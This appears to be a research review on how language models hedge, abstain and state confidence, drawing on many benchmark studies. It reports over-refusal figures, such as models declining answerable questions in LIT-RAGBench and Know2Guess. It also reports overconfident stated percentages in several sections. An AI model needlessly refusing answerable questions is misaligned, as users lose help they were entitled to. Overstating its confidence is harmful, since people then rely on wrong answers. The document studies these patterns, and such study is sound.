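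Hedging also differed between models, even those from the same developer. Google's Gemma 4 hedged 39% of its wrong answers, about twice the rate of the older Gemma 3 (19%). Of the other three models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next hedged 29%, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 20% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super about 18%.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a similarly large gap between a Qwen model and a Llama model in a system that weighs a model's own knowledge against a supplied text. The Qwen model wrote no confidence marker in 67% of its answers, compared with 29% for the Llama model. The Llama model used more hedges (29% of answers against 8%) but also more strengtheners (42% against 24%), so a model that comments on its confidence more often doesn't necessarily sound less sure.

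How often models hedge also depends on the language of the conversation. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) gave models examples of answers with epistemic markers and then counted the markers they produced. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were hedges. Strengtheners made up 42% of markers in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. The paper reports that these differences broadly match linguists' findings about speakers of each language, so the models seem to have learned some human habits of hedging.

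### Human and model essays

Models hedge much more in essays than in short factual answers, which give a writer little room to express doubt. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human essays all predate ChatGPT's release.

The comparison distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but neither ties a claim to evidence nor gives it a definite strength. Genuine markers, such as "may" and "some studies suggest", do at least one of these.

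| Writers | Genuine markers per 100 sentences | Performed hesitancy per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28 | 6 |
| Human non-experts | 18 | 6 |
| Language models | 24 | 11 |

The models used almost as many genuine markers as the experts, and about twice as much performed hesitancy as either the experts or the non-experts. They left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with 3% for experts and 8% for non-experts.

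The instructions for these essays, however, told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which Bakhshi thinks probably raised their number of genuine markers. Software also did the labeling, without a systematic check against human judgment, and genuine doubt is hard to tell apart from performed doubt. The result does show that models have plenty of hedging vocabulary, so their plain answers to factual questions must have some other cause.

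### Questions about things that don't exist

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested abstention with more than 60,000 invented concepts. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real terms and names into phrases such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. A few of the remaining concepts could still exist, but nearly any specific fact a model gives about them must be made up.

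Researchers asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. Another model classified each reply as abstaining or not. Its labels agreed well with those of four human annotators on a sample of 120 replies.

| Model | "Does it exist?" (terms) | "What does it mean?" (terms) | All four questions (terms and names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 74% | 92% |
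| Qwen 3 8B | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 67% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 45% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 91% | 33% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 96% | 45% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67% | 13% | 29% |

(The figures are abstention rates. The last column is an average over the four questions, with invented terms and invented names counting equally.)

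Every model in the table abstained less often when asked what an invented term meant than when asked whether it existed. Questions about dates and places also presuppose that a term exists, but they didn't always reduce abstention. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 99% of the questions about when a term originated, compared with 86% of those about whether it existed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B rejected 96% of the invented terms when asked whether they existed, but explained more than half of them when asked what they meant. Its replies therefore depended heavily on what the question presupposed, even for terms it could recognize as invented.

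Larger models sometimes abstained less often than smaller ones. When asked where an invented event or work was located, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 abstained 84% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter version 57%. Abstention also fell from 96% for the small Llama model to 64% for the large one. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, which reason before they answer, abstained less than most of the other models.

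Jung and Gonen counted five kinds of reply as abstention:

- admitting doubt or ignorance;
- suggesting a similar real concept, in case the user made a typing error;
- asking for more context;
- breaking the name into parts and guessing what it might mean;
- declining to give the requested detail while still assuming that the concept exists.

Only the first is clearly an "I don't know". A guess from the parts of a name is closer to a hedged answer. The mix varied between models, but most responded to invented concepts much as they did to rare real ones. With common concepts, there was a larger share of abstentions in which the model treated the concept as real and rejected only the question, for instance because the concept had no date of origin.

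An abstention can still contain false information. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, but then described a 2017 train derailment near Atlanta's airport. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or invented.

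High abstention rates can also come from general caution. The three small models that abstained most on invented concepts, two from the Qwen family and Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Across models and question types, abstention rates for invented concepts predicted those for rare real concepts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with only 0.32 for common concepts. The test is therefore relevant to obscure real facts, such as the name of a small town's mayor.

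### Differences between developers

Some developers' models were already abstaining often in 2024, according to SimpleQA results from that period in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o left only 1% of the questions unanswered and got 61% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku left 75% unanswered and got 20% wrong, although it knew far fewer of the answers. The share left unanswered ranged from 35% to 75% across Anthropic's models and from 1% to 29% across OpenAI's.

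Telling models to abstain when unsure did not remove the differences between them. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave models 6,000 difficult questions and told them that abstaining was better than a wrong answer. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but gave wrong answers to just 26% of the rest, or about 22% of all questions. Grok 4, from xAI, was as accurate as GPT-5 but gave wrong answers to only about 39% of all questions.

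More recent models differ just as much. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight assistants 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question had four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version, the researchers replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct choice.

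| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0% | 2% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 51% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 74% |

OpenAI's models were at both ends of the range, so knowing a new model's developer isn't enough to predict how it will behave. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models may often not have known the right answer even when it was listed, in which case abstaining was reasonable with or without it. The list of options also made it clear that the models could abstain, which a user's question normally doesn't. Language models wrote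 and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them.

Rates from one test don't carry over to another. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both declined about half the questions, although other tests show a gap between the two developers' models. The *KGHaluBench* results also imply that Gemma 2 9B abstained on fewer than 3% of questions, but in PhantomBench it abstained on about 85% of the questions about invented concepts. Llama 3.1 8B recognized as many of the subjects in *KGHaluBench* as Gemma 2 did, but it abstained on about 31% of questions and gave false answers to 30%, compared with 59% for Gemma 2.

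A model that abstains often can also decline questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested how well models answer questions from documents supplied with the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 declined needlessly 26% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Developers can also make abstention a goal. *Jais 3* (2026), a company's report on its own family of models for Arabic and English, says that the models mostly abstain when they can't answer a factual question correctly. Two of the three leading models used for comparison nearly always guessed. The Jais 3 result is for the models' most thorough reasoning setting.

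None of these tests puts the same questions to 2023 assistants and current ones, so the size of the change since then is uncertain. *Know2Guess* (2026) comes closest, with small open models from several generations. Google's older FLAN models almost never abstained. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, abstained on 11% of the questions where it should have. Qwen3-8B abstained every time it should have, but it also declined 36% of the questions it was supposed to answer. The newer Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and declined only 6% of those it was supposed to answer.

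## When a model does express confidence, does it match what the model knows?

The confidence a model expresses matches what it knows only loosely. Models often hedge answers that they would repeat every time, and they plainly state others that they would change if asked again. When the best recent models give their confidence as a percentage, the figure helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but several models from 2026 still claim far more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Token probabilities and other internal signals are usually a better guide than the wording to whether an answer is right, though they are imperfect too.

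### Markers written into the prompt

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou and colleagues added their fifty openings to prompts from four sets of trivia questions and measured how often GPT-3 then gave the right answer. It was right 47% of the time after hedges and 40% after strengtheners. If GPT-3 had learned the literal meaning of the openings, it should have been right more often after strengtheners.

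Individual phrases differed more than these averages. Some results for GPT-3 on the question set TriviaQA are:

| Opening | Coded as | Right |
|---|---|---|
| "Online says it's" | Hedge | 66% |
| None | | 63% |
| "Wikipedia confirms it's" | Strengthener | 60% |
| "I would need to double check but maybe it's" | Hedge | 56% |
| "I'm certain it's" | Strengthener | 42% |

On questions about capital cities, the opening "We realize it's" lowered accuracy to 14%, while many other openings left it at 100%. Factive verbs such as "realize" and "know" caused most of the overall gap between strengtheners and hedges.

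Zhou and colleagues checked whether some phrases lowered accuracy simply because they were rare, but found no link between how predictable a phrase was and how accurate the answers were. Hedges didn't raise the probability GPT-3 gave to right answers either. When it answered TriviaQA questions correctly, that probability averaged 53% after a hedge and 55% after a strengthener. The researchers favor the explanation that the model copies how people use these phrases. Strengtheners are more common in Stack Exchange questions than in answers, so the model may be less likely to give a good answer after one.

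This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't change the training text to see whether the effect changed too. The Stack Exchange difference also depends almost entirely on "I know". Another possible explanation is that people rarely follow "We realize it's" with the name of a city, and more often with something like "a difficult question". The scoring program checked only the next ten tokens for the right answer. "Wikipedia confirms it's" expresses just as much certainty, but a name follows it naturally, and the model did well with it. In both explanations, the model has learned what usually comes after a phrase rather than what the phrase implies about the truth.

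The test used 200 questions from each of three sets and 53 questions about capitals, all with single-token answers. The effect was also smaller in stronger models. On TriviaQA, hedges led boosters such as "I'm certain" by 8 percentage points in the largest GPT-3 model, 5 in a post-trained successor and 3 in GPT-4.

The results for percentages need even more caution. The opening "I'm 90% sure it's" led to the right answer 57% of the time, but that figure comes from only 50 questions per set, and the researchers, not the model, chose the percentage. An opening can't make a model right 90% of the time on questions it can't answer, and a model that knew the answers would have to get most of them wrong on purpose to match "I'm 10% sure". The experiment shows that prompt wording can change an answer, but it doesn't test whether the confidence a model expresses on its own matches what it knows.

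### Hedges compared with repeated answers

For that, researchers need markers that the model chooses itself, and something to compare them with. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared the wording of an answer with how consistently the model gives it. For an answer that makes a single claim, their score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

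Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to the claim, judging only by its wording. A second language model estimated it, and its estimates broadly agreed with a survey of how people interpret phrases that express degrees of certainty. The researchers measured confidence by drawing 20 more answers to the same question and calculating the share that did not contradict the first.

Suppose a model names Nouadhibou as the capital of Mauritania, and 8 of the 20 further answers name another city. Its confidence is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. Three ways of wording the answer would then score as follows (the decisiveness values are invented):

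| Answer | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "It's Nouadhibou" | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| "It's probably Nouadhibou" | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| "I doubt it, but maybe Nouadhibou" | 0.1 | 0.5 |

All three answers are wrong, but the second still scores high because the formula measures only how well the wording matches the model's consistency, not whether the answer is true. A model that repeats a misconception in every sample counts as perfectly faithful if it states the misconception without hedging.

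A model that never hedges would score well on easy questions, where it gives the same answer every time. Yona and colleagues therefore sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and weighted each group equally, so that such a model scores about 0.5 on any set of questions. They tested three of Google's Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a set of real search queries and a set of questions with many obscure subjects. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. With a prompt to hedge if uncertain, they scored between 0.51 and 0.70. Adding examples to that prompt raised GPT-4's score on the set with many obscure subjects from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53.

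A model could match the best score, 0.70, without hedging the right answers. One that made every answer sound exactly half sure would score 0.75 by the same formula, because its wording would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is better evidence, and it was weak in two of the best-scoring combinations of model and prompt. Models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and plainly stated some that they gave inconsistently.

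The score also leaves out abstentions, which rose from 1% to 10% of replies when the prompt asked for hedging. If a model abstained on the questions where it was least consistent, its score didn't reflect that. The models are old now, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) still describes language models as poor at conveying their uncertainty faithfully.

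### Do models have their own meanings for hedges?

Models could also score low because they use hedges differently from people. A model might write "perhaps" whenever it would repeat its answer nine times out of ten, and if it did so consistently, a user could learn what its "perhaps" means. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions to see whether each model's hedges had consistent meanings of this kind.

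They told the models to use a marker when uncertain, and measured confidence by repeated sampling, as Yona and colleagues had. They counted plain statements as a marker too. For each marker, they averaged the model's confidence over the sentences that contained it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same marker.

On new questions from the same set, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from other sets. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Errors were larger on other sets partly because the same marker, such as "probably", tended to go with higher confidence on sets where the model was more accurate.

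The markers also had similar meanings. Within a set, their average confidence varied by only 8% to 29% of the mean. GPT-5's figure is 16%, so if its markers averaged 0.8, a typical marker would be about 0.13 above or below that. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction errors, but its markers varied by only 8%, and its confidence is easy to predict if nearly all its markers mean the same thing.

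Most models did keep their markers in a similar order from one set to another, but much of this agreement disappeared when Liu and Cohan left out plain statements. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order everywhere and 0 means no relation, fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small Qwen model still kept its order. For most of the others, whether an answer contains a hedge is informative, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little. Telling four of the models that they had good access to their own uncertainty made the markers' meanings even more alike.

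### Stated percentages

Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage avoids the problem of interpreting words and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Early results were mixed. According to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that asking a model for a probability can produce a meaningful estimate, while Xiong and colleagues found that such estimates are often too high, although more capable models tend to do better.

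Results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, show how both can be true. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked it for a confidence with each answer to 200 questions of each kind:

| Questions | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 91.5% | 94% |
| Science | 92.5% | 73% |
| School mathematics | 92.4% | 24% |

GPT-4o was well calibrated on trivia, but its confidence was nearly the same for all three subjects, so the match on trivia was partly luck. Its mathematics score was probably low because the prompt left little room for working through the problems. When the researchers added the correct explanation to the prompt, accuracy in mathematics rose from 24% to 97%, while stated confidence rose only from 92% to 99%.

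*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions written for the purpose. They covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and result:

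$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either around 25% or above 80%. Not every model was overconfident; Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

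A human volunteer, who had one minute per question and could use the internet, had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. But the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates, and the volunteer got only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who is right a share $a$ of the time and always states $a$ as their confidence scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.208 at the volunteer's accuracy and 0.143 at Gemini's. The volunteer's confidence estimates therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's did, although this is a single person, and some of the advantage may have come from knowing when a search had succeeded.

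The newest models also vary widely. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text and say how sure they were:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 11% |

All four of these models were overconfident, DeepSeek's by far the most, while the Claude models in the test understated their confidence. The stated percentages could still help identify answers that were more likely to be right. When Gemini 4 Argon gave a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 15% over all its answers.

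A model can also be most overconfident when its user most needs a warning. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested systems that look for evidence before they answer. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right only about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test but mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other material.

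The gap was even larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only about 10% of the conjectures. This setup somewhat exaggerates overconfidence, because the model tends to choose problems where it has overestimated its chances. This selection effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

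Evidence on whether reasoning before answering improves stated confidence is mixed. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. Yona and colleagues (2026) cite two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models. But *Calibration Is Not Enough* found only minor differences on short questions, where there is little to reason about. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) measured a calibration error of 0.178 for the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on one group of factual question sets and 0.542 on another.

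People are often overconfident too, but they seem to learn more from their own performance. Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to estimate how well they would do on tasks such as trivia and a drawing game, and then how well they had done. Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University news story, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that both groups started out overconfident, but only the people lowered their estimates afterwards. In the drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14. The researchers collected data over two years with successive versions of the chatbots, so the problem wasn't limited to one release. However, these estimates were for a whole task, and a model that misjudges its total score could still give useful confidence percentages for single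 answers.

### Confidence in being right or readiness to answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that the percentage a model states reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer more than whether the answer is correct. In his experiments, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and replacing it with "I don't know". The request for a rating didn't mention this later choice.

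Kumaran measured how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Across four models that don't reason before answering and two sets of multiple-choice questions, adjusted token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and stated numbers scored between 0.51 and 0.68. One model, Gemma 4, gave 100 as its confidence for more than 98% of its answers on one set, which made the number useless there.

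Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later abstain much better than it predicted whether the model was correct. When confidence was stated as a number, its score for predicting abstention was typically 0.20 higher than its score for predicting correctness. For token probabilities, the difference was typically only 0.02.

Stated confidence could still be just a noisy estimate of the chance of being right. If a model abstained whenever that estimate fell below some limit, the estimate would predict the decision to abstain better than it predicted correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder predicted abstention but was barely related to correctness. He also found that stated confidence tracked the decision more closely than it tracked correctness in four reasoning models. The models still abstained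 more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so their readiness to answer depended partly on what they knew.

### Signals inside the model

A model that fails to express doubt may lack an internal signal of which questions it can answer, or it may have that signal and not act on it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, argue for the second. They studied ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half the task was to answer answerable questions, and the other half was to abstain when a question had no definite answer or the supplied text lacked the necessary information.

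Before a model writes its first token, it computes a raw score for every token, from which the probabilities follow. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

If Δ is positive, the model leans toward answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, so the most likely opening of an answer was about $e^{3.25}$, or 26, times as probable as the most likely opening of an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched what the model went on to do.

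Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. On average, a random answerable question had a higher Δ than a random unanswerable one 81% of the time. But Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward layer, the two main kinds of component in these models. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. Only the gates on components that mattered resisted the pressure. These components, which they call the commit-abstain circuit, typically made up about 5% of the total.

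The components that favor answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that favor abstaining come later, often too late or too weakly to reverse the decision. Some results complicate this account. Switching off the components that favor answering made models answer more unanswerable questions, apparently because these components also help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Moderately strengthening the components that favor abstaining made models more cautious but no better at choosing when to abstain. Wrongly attempted answers fell from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, but needless abstentions rose from 32% to 42% of answerable ones.

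A small network that the researchers trained to read the circuit provides better evidence of unused information. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ, and reduced needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. A network that read the same number of randomly chosen components outside the circuit did no better than Δ. The trained network also improved decisions on two sets of questions it hadn't seen in training, by about 7 percentage points on average. The models therefore contained information about whether a question was answerable that their first words didn't fully reflect. But the network learned to extract this information from labeled examples, so the result doesn't show that a model could report it if asked.

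The study also doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. A model may detect that a supplied text doesn't name a town's mayor without being able to detect that its own memory of the name is unreliable. The patterns in Gemma 2 that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones are closer to this problem of unreliable memory. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* is also closer to it, because it examined the internal state of reasoning models just before they answered factual questions. A simple formula fitted to this state gave much better calibrated estimates than the models' own percentages, including on held-back question sets.

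But even a well-calibrated confidence estimate may fail to pick out the wrong answers. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's internal signals often lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the studies they review, a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model at the low end of this range that got 25% of its answers wrong. To bring its errors down to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers.

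## Does the confident style come from pretraining text or from later training?

Pretraining text and later training both contribute to the confident style, but to different parts of it. Imitation of human answers is enough to explain why models answer mostly in plain statements. It doesn't explain why most assistants in 2023 used more strengtheners than hedges, because human answers and base models use more hedges than strengtheners. That reversal appeared after training on human preferences. A third possible cause is that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, rarely give credit for "I don't know", which could explain why models guess but not why they leave out hedges.

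The three explanations predict different things at different stages of training:

| Explanation | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human answers | Mostly plain, more hedges than strengtheners, few abstentions | Little change, unless the example answers differ from the pretraining text |
| Human preference for confident text | No prediction | Fewer hedges |
| Scoring that rewards guesses | No prediction | Fewer abstentions, no change in hedges |

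### Markers before and after preference training

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues compared models from different stages of training. Three came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, one trained on example answers, and one trained on human preferences. They also compared base versions of Llama 2 with the chat versions, which Meta had trained on both examples and preferences. They gave all of these models exam questions, using the same kinds of prompts as for the nine assistants described earlier.

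The base models and the model trained only on example answers wrote more hedges than strengtheners, while the models trained on preferences did the reverse. In the GPT-3 family, training on example answers therefore didn't cause the reversal by itself. The base models' pattern also resembles that of Stack Exchange answers.

However, most of the prompts asked the model to express its certainty. The comparison therefore shows which kind of marker a model picks when asked for one, but little about how often it answers plainly when the prompt doesn't ask for a marker. Base models also follow instructions unreliably, so some of their hedges may have come from continuing the wording of the prompt. The smallest Llama 2 chat model was an exception to the reversal, since it still hedged more than it stressed certainty even after preference training.

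### How strongly people prefer answers without hedges

To find out why preference training might have this effect, Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chat assistant. They gave it 183 questions about capital cities, with replies that used 30 common openings, and averaged the scores:

| Wording | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
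| Strengthener | 0.82 |
| Hedge | −1.86 |

Only the differences between these scores matter. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, using the rule

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If we apply this rule to the averages, the reward model expects people to prefer a plain statement to a hedged one 99.7% of the time, and a strengthener to a hedge 94% of the time. It also expects them to prefer a plain statement to a strengthener 96% of the time.

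The model therefore scores answers without markers even higher than answers that express certainty. An assistant trained to raise that score would learn to drop both kinds of marker, and to use a strengthener only when the prompt demanded a marker. The assistants of 2023 behaved much like this, both with the bare prompt and when asked to express their certainty.

This result comes from a single reward model, though, and the paper's description suggests that each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's", with no city after it. If so, the scores may partly reflect how the reward model treats unfinished answers.

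The human choices used to train the reward model show a much weaker preference. Zhou and colleagues counted markers in four collections of text pairs that OpenAssistant had used for training, with one chosen and one rejected text in each pair.

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | Chance that a text with this wording was the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
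| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

(The last column follows from the other two, because there are as many chosen texts as rejected ones.)

Both differences are statistically significant but small. A text with a hedge was only slightly more likely to lose than to win, and a text with a strengthener did almost as badly. When Zhou and colleagues compared the kinds of text directly, hedged text won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a strengthener. Plain text won 9% more often than text with a strengthener. These figures don't fit together well. If people prefer plain text to strengtheners by 9% and strengtheners to hedges by 8%, they should prefer plain text to hedges by nearly twice the 9% observed.

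Raters may also have rejected hedged texts for reasons other than the hedge. People hedge more when they are unsure, so hedged answers are probably wrong more often, and a rater who cared only about correctness would reject more of them. The counts don't separate the effect of wording from the effect of correctness. Also, one of the four collections compares summaries rather than answers, and another, Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, is synthetic. A better test would show people two versions of the same answer that differ only in the hedge.

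Even a weak preference can have a large effect, however, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores highest. A common form of preference training rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. With $\beta$ as the weight of that penalty, the best possible result for an answer $y$ is

$$\pi_{\text{after}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{before}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

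Suppose people choose the plain version of an answer over the hedged one 53% of the time. By the rule for pairs, the plain version scores ln(53/47) = 0.12 higher. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a plain answer by $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3. A model that hedged 10% of its answers before this training would hedge only 3% afterwards. A preference too slight for any rater to notice could therefore remove two thirds of a model's hedges, though real training usually stops short of the optimum assumed here.

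These tests used models that are now several generations old, and assistants have probably come to hedge more since. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six newer model pairs, but it measured calibration and didn't count hedges and strengtheners, so it doesn't show whether preference training still reverses which of the two is more common.

### Why scoring rewards guesses

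Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors persist because of how benchmarks score answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

They prove that under this kind of scoring, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Some answer other than an abstention must be right, so the model must give at least one such answer a nonzero probability of being right. That answer has a higher expected score than an abstention.

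A penalty for wrong answers changes this, as it does in exams for people. Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The formula for exam guesses then becomes $E = (p-t)/(1-t)$, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance $p$ of being right is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain and score zero.

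| Required confidence $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

No single confidence threshold suits every purpose, because an error about an elevator's load limit matters more than an error about an acronym. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a scoring rule in each test question. A model could then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

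"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks that featured in four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" may still score lower there than an answer with factual errors, because a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. The ten are not a random sample of all benchmarks, and some less prominent tests do treat "I don't know" as the right answer to certain questions. But developers often report results on several of these ten when they release a model.

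Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring rule matters. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered nearly everything, while GPT-5-mini left most questions unanswered:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a 1-point penalty, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When prompted to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from its abstentions, not from a lack of knowledge.

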